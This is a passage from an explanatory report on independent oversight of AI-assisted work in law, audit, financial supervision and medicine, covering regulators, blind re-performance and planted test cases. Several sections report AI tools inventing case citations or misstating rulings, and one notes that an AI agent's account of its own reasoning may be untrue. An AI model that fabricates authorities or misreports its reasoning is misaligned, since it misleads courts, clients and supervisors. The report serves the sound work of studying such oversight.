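An AI can also cite a real case and misstate what the court decided. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that AI tools from the two main legal databases often did this. For example, a tool asked about temporary insanity might give a sensible-sounding answer and cite a case that didn't support it. Looking up the citation would only confirm that the case exists, so someone would have to read the case to find the mistake.

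In *Leiske v. Kidd*, the opposing side read the cases cited in a brief and told the Delaware court that the brief contained invented quotations and false statements of law. The lawyer responsible filed a correction the next day that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions in place, and the opposing side objected again. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. According to Brinsa, the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees.

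AI can help with this kind of checking too. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs, added examples of AI-written case summaries, and had models look for the mistakes. GPT-5 with search tools found 84% of the errors, including 83% of the misrepresented decisions, but about 59% of its warnings were false alarms. The excerpts also typically had only two citations, while a long brief can have hundreds. The tools also found more than ten real citation mistakes in filed appeal briefs from before 2022, though these were only typing errors.

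Omissions are as hard to spot in a brief as in a medical record. Williams notes that a reviewer has to redo the research to find a missing precedent. The opposing lawyer often does that research anyway and will cite a precedent that helps their own client.

Opposing lawyers have little reason to point out an argument that would have helped the other side. Suppose a tenant's lawyer relies on an AI summary that leaves out the tenant's best defence. The landlord's lawyer may notice, but usually has no duty to mention it. In England, solicitors must tell the court about cases and statutes they know of that are likely to affect the outcome, even if these hurt their client. That duty covers some missing law, but not a missing fact or a bad choice of strategy. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) counts arguments that quietly hurt the client as one kind of AI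 legal mistake. Opponents are least likely to correct mistakes of this kind.

Much legal work never reaches a court. Suppose a lawyer advises a client to drop an injury claim because an AI tool wrongly indicated that the deadline had passed. The client has no reason to doubt the advice, and no judge or opponent sees the mistake because the claim is never brought.

The lawyer on the other side of a contract may be happy to leave in a clause that favours their own client. If both lawyers misunderstand a clause, they may not find out until the parties have a dispute years later, if ever. A settlement can end a case before anyone tests the arguments behind it. In an unopposed filing, the judge has to find the errors alone. *Ayinde* came close to both situations, because the parties settled the main dispute and the council had filed no defence when the deputy judge ordered housing.

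### What an opponent adds when everyone trained together

Opposing lawyers and judges usually have much the same legal training as the lawyer who made the mistake. They can still catch invented citations, because that requires only a reason to look and access to a public record. In *Ayinde*, a council employee asked for copies of the cited cases, which didn't require a different understanding of housing law.

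Shared professional habits help explain why others missed the fake citations. The law centre in *Ayinde* didn't normally check its barristers' citations, and its staff had not imagined that a barrister would rely on cases that didn't exist. The judge who referred *Al-Haroun* wrote that courts must be able to "rely without question" on lawyers' integrity. That trust saves much time when lawyers read the cases they cite, but it became a weakness when some began filing citations that no one had read.

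The opponent's role matters more when the problem is weak reasoning. A lawyer who would privately accept an argument still has to look for its flaws if the client is paying to defeat it. This probably makes an opponent better at finding mistakes than a colleague who reviews the same brief out of courtesy. But opponents can attack only the weaknesses they recognise. If both lawyers and the judge learned the same mistaken rule, or used AI models that omit the same precedent, the argument may go unchallenged.

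The check is also weaker when the other side can't afford a lawyer. Liu and colleagues point out that people representing themselves often lack access to commercial legal databases. These litigants also may not know that a qualified lawyer's citation could be fake. If they don't look it up, only the judge and court staff are left to do so.

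## Can audit and financial regulators check firms that use AI?

An audit has no opposing side to look for mistakes. The company that pays for it usually hopes for a clean report, and the investors who might want a tougher one never see the working papers. Lawmakers have tried to address this by creating public inspectorates that can read those papers.

### A chain of checks

Suppose a company reports £5 million in sales to a distributor for December, but a side agreement lets the distributor return all the goods. The company probably shouldn't have counted the sales yet. Its auditor compares the accounts with contracts, invoices and bank records, and can ask the distributor to confirm the terms. A public inspector may later choose this audit for review, read the file and ask the audit team whether they had enough evidence for their opinion.

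The auditor can get evidence from outside the company, but the inspector works mainly from what the auditor collected and wrote down. If an AI tool scanned every sale and missed a problem, the audit file will show a completed test with no problems. To find the mistake, the inspector would have to distrust the tool or go back to the contracts.

A company pays its auditor, much as the factories in Gujarat paid theirs. It can't reward a lenient inspector in the same way, because the PCAOB, which inspects audit firms in the US, is funded by a compulsory fee on public companies and brokers. But the SEC has to approve both the fee and the budget, according to the PCAOB's *Strategic Plan and Annual Budget*, so the PCAOB still depends on politically appointed commissioners even though it is financially independent of audit firms.

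### Why inspection left the profession

Until the early 2000s, large American audit firms reviewed each other. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, and gave it a clean report that came out weeks after Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2002, after more accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). According to a PCAOB statement on its 2026 budget, the vote was almost unanimous and the aim was to restore trust in American capital markets.

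In Britain, the accountants' professional institutes used to inspect audits. After Enron, the government reviewed this arrangement, and from 2004 a unit under the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) inspected the audits of listed and other major companies.

Before these reforms, audit firms reviewed each other, so a firm that criticised a rival knew that its rivals would review it too. The reforms removed that conflict of interest, but they did less to make inspectors' judgement independent, because inspectors have to understand audits and inspectorates still recruit many of them from audit firms.

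### What British firms knew about their own tools

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest British audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) approve automated tools before auditors rely on them. It covered software that assesses risks or gathers audit evidence, including machine learning that searches every sale or accounting entry for unusual patterns. At the time, the firms were using generative AI mainly in chatbots to help staff, not to produce audit evidence.

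All six firms tested whether a tool worked as intended before releasing it. But some had no formal written policy for approving tools, and some older tools had never been through the approval process. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations on their approval forms. The firms acknowledged that their procedures might not cover the extra risks of AI, such as biased results or results that nobody can explain. They were planning changes, although auditors were already using AI tools.

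None of the firms formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. They mostly counted how many audit teams used the popular tools, and typically did so to manage software licences. Testing a tool before release can show that it does what its designers wanted, but not whether auditors who use it find more misstatements or stop looking at anything it doesn't flag.

Firms may also have a reason not to find out how often their AI tools fail. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that close monitoring can count against a regulated firm because it creates evidence of failures, while a firm that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance. Their study, which Microsoft funded, isn't about auditors, but the argument applies well to them. For example, if an audit firm discovered that its tool missed a third of false sales, it would have to decide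 what to do about every past audit that had relied on the tool.

Inspectors may not see how well a firm tested its tools, because firms keep those records centrally rather than in the audit file. This avoids a lot of duplication, but an inspector who reads only the file has to trust that the firm tested the tool properly. Most of the firms also approve tools through their global networks, and in some cases the British firm does no further testing. One faulty tool could therefore affect audits in many countries, even though the files would look normal to each national inspector.

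The review has limits of its own. The FRC relied mainly on the firms' answers to questions it sent in April 2024, followed by meetings, a reading of their policies and a look at a small sample of tools. It wanted to understand the firms' procedures and did not set out to check whether the tools gave the right answers. The answers are now more than two and a half years old, and the firms may have improved since. Still, the finding about measurement is fairly credible, because the firms had no obvious reason to understate what they measured. (The FRC's own web version of the review warns that an AI tool converted it from a PDF and that nobody checked the result.)

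### Guidance on generative and agentic AI

In March 2026 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published guidance on using generative and agentic AI in audits, which it called the first from any audit regulator. The guidance offers a framework for deciding how much confidence to place in a tool's output. Firms must use their professional judgement to choose precautions, because the right ones depend on the tool and its use. The human auditor remains accountable. The FRC said it was setting out good practice, not responding to known failures in audit quality.

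One example in the guidance is an AI tool that reviews contracts to help test a company's revenue. Contracts that such a tool misses are hard to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 2,000 sales contracts, 40 of which let the customer return the goods, and that the AI finds 30 of the 40. An auditor who reads those 30 will find no errors. The ten it missed are among the other 1,970 contracts, and a random sample of 50 from that group has less than a one-in-four chance of including even one. The auditor would have to read about 500 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

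An inspector checking whether the auditor had missed anything would face the same time constraint, with many other audits to inspect. Redoing the test from the original contracts without the tool (blind re-performance) would answer the question, but it would use up much of the time the AI had saved.

The FRC does not appear to have published findings yet on how firms apply the guidance or whether it has improved their audits.

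### A smaller PCAOB with new leaders

The SEC appoints the PCAOB's board and has replaced all but one member under President Trump. George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, describes the changes in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, took office in February 2026.

The PCAOB's budget fell from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026, with pay cuts of 52% for the chair and 42% for the other board members (Ho, 2025, *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move Following SEC Pressure*). The board has approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, which the SEC must still accept (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

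SEC chair Paul Atkins called the PCAOB's 2026 cuts "a crucial check on the considerable authority" that the board has over audit firms, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). In the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the 2026 Budget*, a board member described the cuts more mildly, saying that the new budget was only 3.7% below the board's expected 2025 spending and was meant to save money without weakening investor protection.

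Other changes at the PCAOB have been mixed. In August 2026 it was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). But in November it created five specialist enforcement units to strengthen its investigations (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*).

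Umesh reports that under its new five-year strategy, the PCAOB will concentrate enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. That's a reasonable priority with limited money, but it introduces a kind of outcome bias, because a careless audit does no demonstrable damage if the company's accounts happen to be right.

### Could the PCAOB rely on firms' own tests?

PCAOB staff and an outside council of 12 people have been discussing a different way to inspect firms. Four council members work for accounting firms, and the others come from organizations such as Ford, investor groups and the Canadian inspectorate CPAB, according to the PCAOB announcement. No member is from a Big Four firm (Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC).

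The staff's slides, *Modernizing PCAOB Inspections*, are for discussion only. The board let staff share them but has not adopted or endorsed their ideas.

The slides give more detail on the plan to focus inspections on firms' quality control systems. These systems include rules for training staff, assigning them to audits and controlling their use of AI. Firms already test whether these controls work, and PCAOB staff ask "Is independent testing necessary?" and how far inspectors should use the firms' tests instead of doing their own.

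In the staff's illustration for large firms, inspectors could rely partly on a lower-risk firm's own tests and repeat some of them. They would inspect 10 to 25 audits, plus others chosen for their risk or to test particular controls. At a higher-risk firm, they could not rely on the firm's tests and would inspect 25 to 60 audits, plus additional ones. In recent years, inspectors have looked at about 64 audits at each Big Four firm.

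Inspectors have decent reasons to use firms' own tests. A firm has far more information about its work than visiting inspectors can collect, and repeating good tests wastes time. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that many firms support a greater focus on quality control. One of them, RSM, wants inspectors to ask whether auditors used sound judgement in critical areas, not just whether they made minor technical mistakes.

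But inspectors can use only the tests that firms run. If American firms are like the British firms in the FRC's review, they have no formal measure of how AI affects their audits. A firm could have records showing that its staff completed their AI training and used only approved tools, while one of those tools kept missing the same kind of false sale.

Inspecting fewer audits would also make such a problem harder to find. Suppose a faulty tool has caused mistakes in 5% of a firm's audits. A random sample of 64 audits would include at least one of those about 96% of the time, compared with about 54% for a sample of 15. The firm's past inspection results would also help determine its risk rating, so a firm whose mistakes went unnoticed could get a lower rating and then fewer inspections.

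The PCAOB itself plans to use more AI. The slides describe a pilot, starting in June 2026, of Copilot assistants that help inspectors with tasks such as writing up findings and evaluating quality control. In the longer term, staff suggest AI could do a first pass of each inspection, with people following up and finalising the results. If the models were trained on past inspections, they would probably be good at finding the kinds of deficiencies that earlier inspectors found but poor at finding the kinds they overlooked.

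### Why did serious deficiencies fall to 8%?

In August 2026 the PCAOB published the results of its 2025 inspections. At the Big Four, 8% of the audits inspected had a serious deficiency, compared with 20% in the 2024 inspections and 26% in the 2022 and 2023 inspections. A deficiency counts as serious here if the auditor signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence, even if the company's accounts were right.

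EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. KPMG's 13% was the highest Big Four rate in 2025, but it was lower than any Big Four firm's rate in 2024.

The fall from 20% to 8% is unlikely to be due to chance. With about 64 audits at each firm, the number with serious deficiencies dropped from roughly 51 to 20. Kramer asked the AI model Claude to calculate how often chance would produce a change this large if the underlying rate had stayed the same, and checked its answer of about once in 14,000 times. The calculation assumes that inspectors chose audits in much the same way in both years. If they chose fewer difficult ones in 2025, the rate could have fallen without any change in audit quality.

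The firms' audits had been improving before the new board arrived. The PCAOB's previous leaders announced the fall to 20% in March 2025 and published a staff study of it. It is also hard to give the new chair, Logothetis, all the credit or blame for the next fall. According to the staff slides, inspectors typically do this fieldwork between April and August, so they would have finished most of it months before Logothetis took office.

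However, Kramer calculates that if the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 rate would have been 14% or 17%, depending on the starting year. Inspection results elsewhere don't suggest a sudden worldwide improvement either. In the international survey described earlier, findings became more common between 2022 and 2025, and Canada's inspectorate reported a rate of 16% at the four largest firms. These countries choose audits and count findings differently, so the comparison is rough. But the Big Four share many tools and methods across borders, so a technical breakthrough in the United States should eventually improve results elsewhere.

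**The regulator may have become laxer.** Inspectors may have found the usual problems, and the board may have removed some of them later. Firms receive a draft of their report and have 30 days to challenge it. According to Kramer, one law firm told its clients there had "never been a better time" to challenge findings successfully. In 2025 all four firms' reports had the same date. In 2026 Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July, possibly because the board spent longer on objections from PwC and EY.

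Logothetis and his chief of staff both used to work at EY, the firm with the largest improvement. So did the SEC's chief accountant, who can rule on firms' appeals against findings. Ethics rules may have required some of these people to stay out of decisions about EY, but neither regulator has said whether they did. They might find EY's explanations easier to believe even if they don't want to favour the firm, which would be a form of cultural capture.

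The dates are weak evidence, though. Deloitte's and KPMG's reports came out first, with no sign of a long dispute, and those firms also had unusually good results. Kramer found no sign of an SEC appeal, and the PCAOB would normally have published a redacted report while an appeal was pending. He admits that the whitewash theory rests on one speculation after another, but he finds it even harder to believe that all four firms improved hugely at once.

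Both explanations could be partly right. If the rate would have fallen to 14% under the old practices, the PCAOB could have brought it down to 8% by dropping or downgrading the serious findings on only about 15 of the 256 audits. Some of those decisions might have been justified if inspectors had been treating poor paperwork as a lack of evidence. Some real improvement seems likely, but the published results can't show how much.

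Neither the PCAOB nor the four firms appear to have publicly explained the latest fall. The law keeps drafts, objections and most of the inspection process confidential. But a firm may show this material to its clients' audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's audit. Kramer suggests that these committees ask what changed between the draft and the final report. Congress could ask as well. Over a longer period, a rise in the number of companies correcting their accounts would suggest that the inspections had become too lenient.

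Future results may be even harder to compare. The staff slides propose a new severity scale that would move some findings now counted as serious to a middle category, because other evidence in the file makes a material error unlikely. The new scale may well describe audits more fairly, but it would lower the rate of the most serious findings even if audit quality stayed the same.

### An AI-enabled supervisor for British finance

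Financial supervisors check banks, insurers and advisers directly. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) told firms in November 2026 that they and their senior managers remain responsible when they use AI agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

That rule is difficult to enforce with occasional inspections. Reed and colleagues point out that an AI agent may decide differently when someone tries to reproduce its decision, and that its explanation of its reasoning may be untrue. A supervisor who investigates a bad loan months later might therefore never learn why the agent approved it, or whether it would do so again.

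The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, then one of its executive directors, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) recommends an "agentic supervisory model", in which AI agents would do much of the routine supervision. They would sort the documents firms submit, test the evidence against the FCA's expectations, draft requests for more information and alert staff to unusual results.

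The review describes five roles for people as AI becomes more autonomous, from operating it as a tool to only observing it. It recommends that the FCA go no further than the fourth, in which agents prepare actions for a human supervisor to approve. This keeps people responsible for decisions, but the experiments on automation bias showed that they may approve too readily.

The best argument for this model of supervision is that some problems cannot be seen at any single firm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 lenders use the same AI model, and an update makes it slightly harsher on self-employed people. Each lender's monthly approvals fall from 120 to 110 of its 200 self-employed applicants. That is within the ordinary monthly variation, so no lender has much reason to investigate. Across all 30 lenders, approvals fall from 3,600 to 3,300, which would almost never happen by chance.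 A supervisor that collected these figures from every lender could notice the change within a month.

The FCA's 2026/27 work programme includes using generative AI to review documents and support supervision, with people still making the decisions, according to Digital Watch's *FCA outlines AI-driven plan to modernise financial regulation*. The FCA has also said it plans to become an "agentic regulator", according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*.

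### When a bank and its supervisor use the same model

Firms told the Mills Review that they depend on a few American AI models and a handful of cloud companies. A failure at one supplier could disrupt many firms at once. The review also warns of herding, where firms that use the same models make the same choices. If one lender wrongly rejects a customer, the others may do so too.

Reed and colleagues think herding among AI agents could be faster and stronger than before. They go too far in saying that correlated behaviour among people is always intentional. Surgeons didn't conspire to all perform radical mastectomies, and banks that trusted similar risk models before 2008 could act alike without conspiring. But an update to a shared AI model can change many firms' decisions on the same day, while professional habits usually take years to spread.

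The supervisor's AI can also miss the same problems as the firms' AI. The Cambridge survey showed that many firms and regulators already use models from OpenAI. Suppose a bank's AI writes an explanation of why a risky investment suited a retired customer, and the FCA's AI checks it. If both models overlook the same risk, the explanation will pass. Using different suppliers might help a little, but the experiments described earlier found that models from different companies also share many errors. Mills foresees agents at the FCA communicating directly with agents at firms, which could give people even fewer chances to notice problems.

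The FCA's exposure to this problem depends on what it asks its AI to do. In the example of the 30 lenders, the supervisor only has to count approvals, so it could detect the change even if its own AI came from the lenders' supplier. It would be much more likely to miss the change if it asked that AI whether each lender's reasons for rejecting people sound sensible. The counts still have to come from the firms, however, and Mills accepts that the whole approach depends on them providing timely, good-quality data.

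The review also recommends that the FCA build its own capability to assess AI models, because relying on what firms and suppliers say about them may not be enough. The FCA team would study how models behave in realistic financial uses and share what it learned, but it would not certify the models. The recommendation is nearly the opposite of the idea that PCAOB staff raised as a question in their slides, and neither is settled policy.

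Britain can also regulate some suppliers directly. The government can designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure would threaten the financial system, and Reed and colleagues expected it to have designated major AI providers by the end of 2026. Designation mainly brings duties to manage risks and keep services running. A supplier could meet those duties even if its model gave a bank and the FCA the same wrong answer about the same customer.

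## What would count as a genuinely independent check?

The three kinds of independence are easier to apply as questions about a particular body:

1. Who appoints and pays the checkers, and can those people replace them or cut their budget after an unwelcome finding?
2. Can the body get original evidence, such as the scan, the recording or the contract, or does it see only what the professional wrote?
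3. Has anyone measured how many errors it misses?
4. Can it publish what it finds, and make somebody act on it?
5. Who reviews its own work?

The first question tests whether the reviewer's interests are independent, and the second tests whether the evidence is. The third is the best available test of independent judgement, because a reviewer's qualifications don't show which mistakes the reviewer shares with the profession. The answers to the last two determine whether a good check has any effect and whether anyone would notice if it stopped being good.

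Accurx, which sells an AI scribe, says it reviews a random sample of notes every month and uses each problem it finds to improve the product, according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. That's better than waiting for complaints, but the audit isn't independent because Accurx is checking its own product. A hospital considering the scribe should also ask whether the reviewers listen to the visits or only read the notes, and how many errors they miss.

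American licensing boards do badly on the fifth question. Allensworth found that 1,397 of the 1,790 boards could write their own rules and that few states even arguably supervised them.

Probably no body would pass on all five. Several imperfect bodies can still make a good check between them if they have different weaknesses.

### Doing the work again without seeing the answer

Blind re-performance starts with choosing files at random, so professionals can't predict which ones the overseer will read. In radiology, the reviewer would get the scan and the referral letter but not the first report, and would write a new report without the AI tool. Someone else would then compare the two reports. If they differed in a way that could affect the patient, another expert would decide which was right without knowing who wrote each one.

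Breast screening in England already works partly like this, because two people read every woman's scans. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. The screening software can hide the first reader's opinion by showing only the word "Entered", and it did so for about a third of the women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests after her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that opinion and 69.8% if they couldn't.

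But when the first reader had cleared the woman, the second reader recalled about 2.3% whether or not they could see that decision. These cases matter more to an overseer looking for missed problems, so the English evidence for blinding is weaker than it first looks. A Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite did find a benefit. Screening there detected 83% of cancers with blinded second readers and 76% without, though blinding also led to more biopsies of harmless growths. The English centres mostly chose for themselves whether to blind, so other differences between them could have affected the results. Blinding may matter more when the overseer would otherwise read a fluent explanation instead of a one-word opinion.

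Ordinary peer review, in which the reviewer sees the colleague's report, finds surprisingly few faults. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* contrasts this low rate with disagreement rates of up to 30% or more in blinded studies. According to the paper, some people blame a reluctance to criticise colleagues. Part of the gap also arises because research studies include more abnormal scans.

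Many disagreements also make no difference to the patient. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* covers studies of injured patients' CT scans in which the two readings differed in 26% to 37% of cases. In one of those studies, the second reading changed the care of only 2.3% of patients. An overseer therefore has to decide before the audit which differences will count as errors.

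Blind re-performance removes the influence of the first answer and of the tool that produced it, but not of shared training, so it would probably not have exposed the unnecessary radical mastectomies. Reviewers with a different professional background may help. For example, some of the English screening readers are radiographers, who normally take the images but in this case have advanced training in reading them.

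### Measuring what reviewers miss

A reviewer who redoes the work can still overlook an error. Planting cases with known answers is one way to find out how often this happens.

The Houston Forensic Science Center, a Texas crime laboratory rebuilt as an independent body after a public scandal, has for years tested its analysts without their knowledge. Its quality staff make up cases and submit them as if they were real evidence (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, 2019). Between 2015 and 2018 they submitted 973 samples. Analysts completed 901 of them and recognised only 51 as tests. The programme was still running in autumn 2025 (Houston Forensic Science Center, *Board Packet 01.9.26*, 2026).

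Most laboratories use tests that the analysts know about. *Blind testing in firearms* explains that these tests differ from everyday cases in packaging and paperwork, and that people may behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares such tests to calibrating an instrument. Failing calibration shows that the instrument can't be trusted, but passing doesn't guarantee correct readings in the field.

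Houston's tests are good on secrecy but weaker on the first of the five questions, because the laboratory sets its own tests. An outside body could submit the tests instead. It could also plant test cases among its own reviewers' files and use the results to correct its published figures.

Suppose reviewers check 300 AI-assisted radiology reports and find 6 errors, or 2%. They also receive 50 test reports, each with one known error, and can't tell them from the real ones. They catch 30 of the 50, so their catch rate is 60%. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the 6 they found are 60% of the total:

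estimated errors = errors found / catch rate = 6 / 0.6 = 10

The corrected error rate is 10 out of 300, or 3.3%, and about four errors are still in reports that the reviewers passed.

With only 50 test reports, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%, which would put the total number of errors between about 8 and 13. Sampling only 300 reports adds more uncertainty, so the error rate across all the reports they came from could be anywhere from about 1% to 7%. That range is narrow enough to show whether errors are a serious problem, but too wide to rank hospitals.

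The calculation also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If the reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones, the 300 reports contain 15 errors, not 10.

In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that their best AI model, DeepSeek-R1, caught 83% of 120 real errors from a Chinese hospital's reports, but 94% of 148 errors inserted into English-language reports. The comparison is rough because the reports differ in language and source. But omissions, the inserted errors that the model missed most often, made up 27% of the real errors and only 10% of the inserted ones. If the inserted errors had had the same mix of error types as the real ones, the model would have caught about 88% of them, so the choice of which errors to insert explains about half of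 the gap.

An overseer should plant different kinds of error in roughly the proportions in which they occur. It can estimate those proportions only from errors that somebody has noticed, so it will probably plant too few subtle ones. The corrected figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

### Why comparing two reviewers gives too low a figure

Two reviewers can also estimate the total number of errors by comparing the errors each finds, as in the earlier example of judges and opposing lawyers who each look for invented citations. If one reviewer finds n1 errors, the other finds n2, and they have m errors in common, the estimate is n1 × n2 / m. This method needs no test cases, but it works only if the reviewers' misses are unrelated.

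Suppose a set of files contains 100 errors. Sixty are ordinary slips, and each of two reviewers independently catches 90% of them. The other 40 are plausible AI mistakes, and each reviewer catches only 10% of those. Each reviewer therefore finds 54 slips and 4 AI mistakes, or 58 errors. About 49 errors are on both lists, nearly all of them slips. Estimating the total number of errors from this overlap gives 58 × 58 / 49, or about 69, rather than 100.

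Together the reviewers found 67 errors, so the comparison suggests that they missed only two. They actually missed 33.

If the reviewers catch errors at rates c1 and c2 and both catch a share c12, the estimate is about the true total multiplied by c1·c2 / c12. When their misses are unrelated, c12 equals c1·c2 and the estimate is right. Reviewers who tend to miss the same errors also tend to catch the same ones, which makes c12 larger and the estimate too low. Giving both reviewers the same AI model could easily make this worse, because their lists would match more closely and the result would look more reassuring.

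Planted errors avoid this problem because the overseer knows how many there are. But somebody has to think of each error, so nobody will plant a mistake that the whole profession believes is correct.

### What each member of a mixed panel can add

Zhou and colleagues also asked people with different backgrounds to look for the 120 real errors. Each group had two people, and the table gives each group's average.

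| Reader | All errors caught | Additions caught | Errors of meaning caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists | 78% | 66% | 74% | 0% |
| Junior radiologists | 80% | 84% | 83% | 1% |
| Other doctors | 66% | 58% | 59% | 13% |
| Non-physicians | 38% | 32% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 53% | 93% | 3% |

The non-physicians missed most of the errors and raised the most false alarms, so proofreading medical reports is a poor use of a lay member's time. The junior radiologists and the AI caught a similar number of errors overall, but the radiologists were better at noticing material that should not have been there, and the AI was better at catching errors of meaning. A panel with both would probably catch more than either alone, though the published averages don't show how often both missed the same errors.

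A mixed panel should therefore give its members different jobs. The practitioner redoes the work from the original material. The outsider asks the patient or client what happened and compares the answer with the file. If a patient says she mentioned chest pain and the note leaves it out, a lay member can see the omission as easily as a doctor can. The AI specialist obtains the tool's records, tests the tool on known errors and looks for the same fault in other cases. Each member writes down a conclusion before they meet, so that the most senior member doesn't decide the outcome by speaking first.

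British medical tribunals already combine a doctor, a lay member and usually a lawyer, but they have no regular seat for someone who can question an AI supplier. One specialist could serve many panels without sitting on every case, and might learn more by seeing the same tool across them.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division for organisations that use AI, in which some people watch individual outputs, others study the system's behaviour over days or weeks, and others enforce the rules. It warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. A lay member or AI specialist who can't demand records would be in that position.

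### Checking decisions against what happened later

Later outcomes can reveal a mistake that every available reviewer would have made. The overseer first decides what will count as a miss and how long to wait. It then links each decision to later records and compares the rate of misses between groups, such as doctors with and without a particular tool. Comparing groups matters because people judge a single decision too harshly once they know it ended badly.

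In the English screening study, Cooper and colleagues counted a cancer as missed if a woman who had not been recalled was diagnosed within three years. They had to treat women with no follow-up data as correctly cleared, so they probably undercounted the misses. Some of the counted cancers may also have been invisible at the time of the scan, so comparing groups is more useful than the raw count.

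Britain is moving towards this kind of monitoring for AI medical devices. In October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations of an independent commission led by NHS doctors, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026). The commission concluded that regulators should assess devices throughout their working life and rely less on a single assessment. The device regulator, the MHRA, will work with developers and health services to test ways of doing this.

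The main drawback is the delay, because the hospital may have replaced the AI tool several times after three years. Some professions also never get a clear outcome. For example, a lender learns which of its approved borrowers failed to repay, but not whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

### Keeping a record of what the AI wrote

If a doctor misses a tumour after using an AI tool, the outcome alone doesn't show whether the tool missed it or the doctor ignored a warning. Investigators would need the same kinds of records as in the earlier case of the tired patient, plus a record of which version of the model the doctor used. They should also be able to get these records from the supplier, because otherwise the professional under investigation controls the evidence.

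The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and requires suppliers and the organisations using the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

Even when the EU AI Act's logging rules apply, they will leave large gaps. AI for assessing people's credit counts as high-risk, and so do many medical devices, but a general chatbot that a lawyer or an auditor uses for research usually doesn't. The Act requires logs of events that help to identify risks, which need not include every draft. The logs may be deleted after six months, and a patient might easily complain later than that.

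NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* calls for organisations that use AI scribes to produce a safety case, a hazard log and a monitoring plan. A hazard log lists things that could go wrong, such as a note that omits critical information. An investigator can't use it to find out what the AI wrote about a particular patient.

One company's log may also be incomplete. Reed and colleagues point out that the company that builds a model, the company that adapts it and the firm that uses it each know about different risks.

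### Investigators who don't punish

Aviation separates accident investigation from discipline. Under the international rules on air accidents, investigations are meant only to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. Investigators recover the flight recorders, interview the crew, and publish their findings and recommendations. The aviation regulator can still act against a pilot or an airline.

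England copied this approach for health care with the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which is modelled on Britain's air accident investigators, according to the Nuffield Trust's *What's in the new Health Bill?*. Its staff can enter premises and demand documents, as the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) explains. HSSIB says that evidence from its investigations must stay inside the organisation, and that regulators and courts can't use it in proceedings.

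Barring investigators from passing on what professionals tell them could be especially useful for finding careless use of AI. A doctor who signs AI-written notes without reading them has little reason to tell a medical board, since the admission might be the only proof. The same doctor might tell an investigator who can't pass it on and who wants to know whether the clinic leaves enough time to read the notes.

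HSSIB is investigating how AI scribes in hospitals have contributed to harm and who is accountable for their safety. It expects to report in summer 2027. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* already warns that the routes for recognising and reporting AI incidents may not be developed enough to detect new risks.

In May 2026 the government proposed moving HSSIB's work to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health care providers and can prosecute them. The move would have ended HSSIB's independence. The CQC warned of a conflict of interest, according to Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'*. Patient Safety Learning reported that the CQC's regulatory staff might ask a court for confidential investigation reports while its investigators argued against releasing them. The government dropped the plan in October, according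 to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026).

HSSIB does very well on original evidence but less well on some of the other questions. Its sponsor, the health department, is also responsible for the NHS, the service HSSIB mostly investigates. It can publish recommendations but can't punish anyone who ignores them. A government-commissioned review in 2025 found that patient safety investigations produced many recommendations without tangible improvements. Confidentiality also means that an injured patient may never see the frankest evidence about what went wrong. An investigator like this can usefully supplement a disciplinary body but can't replace one.

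### Should the overseer use AI?

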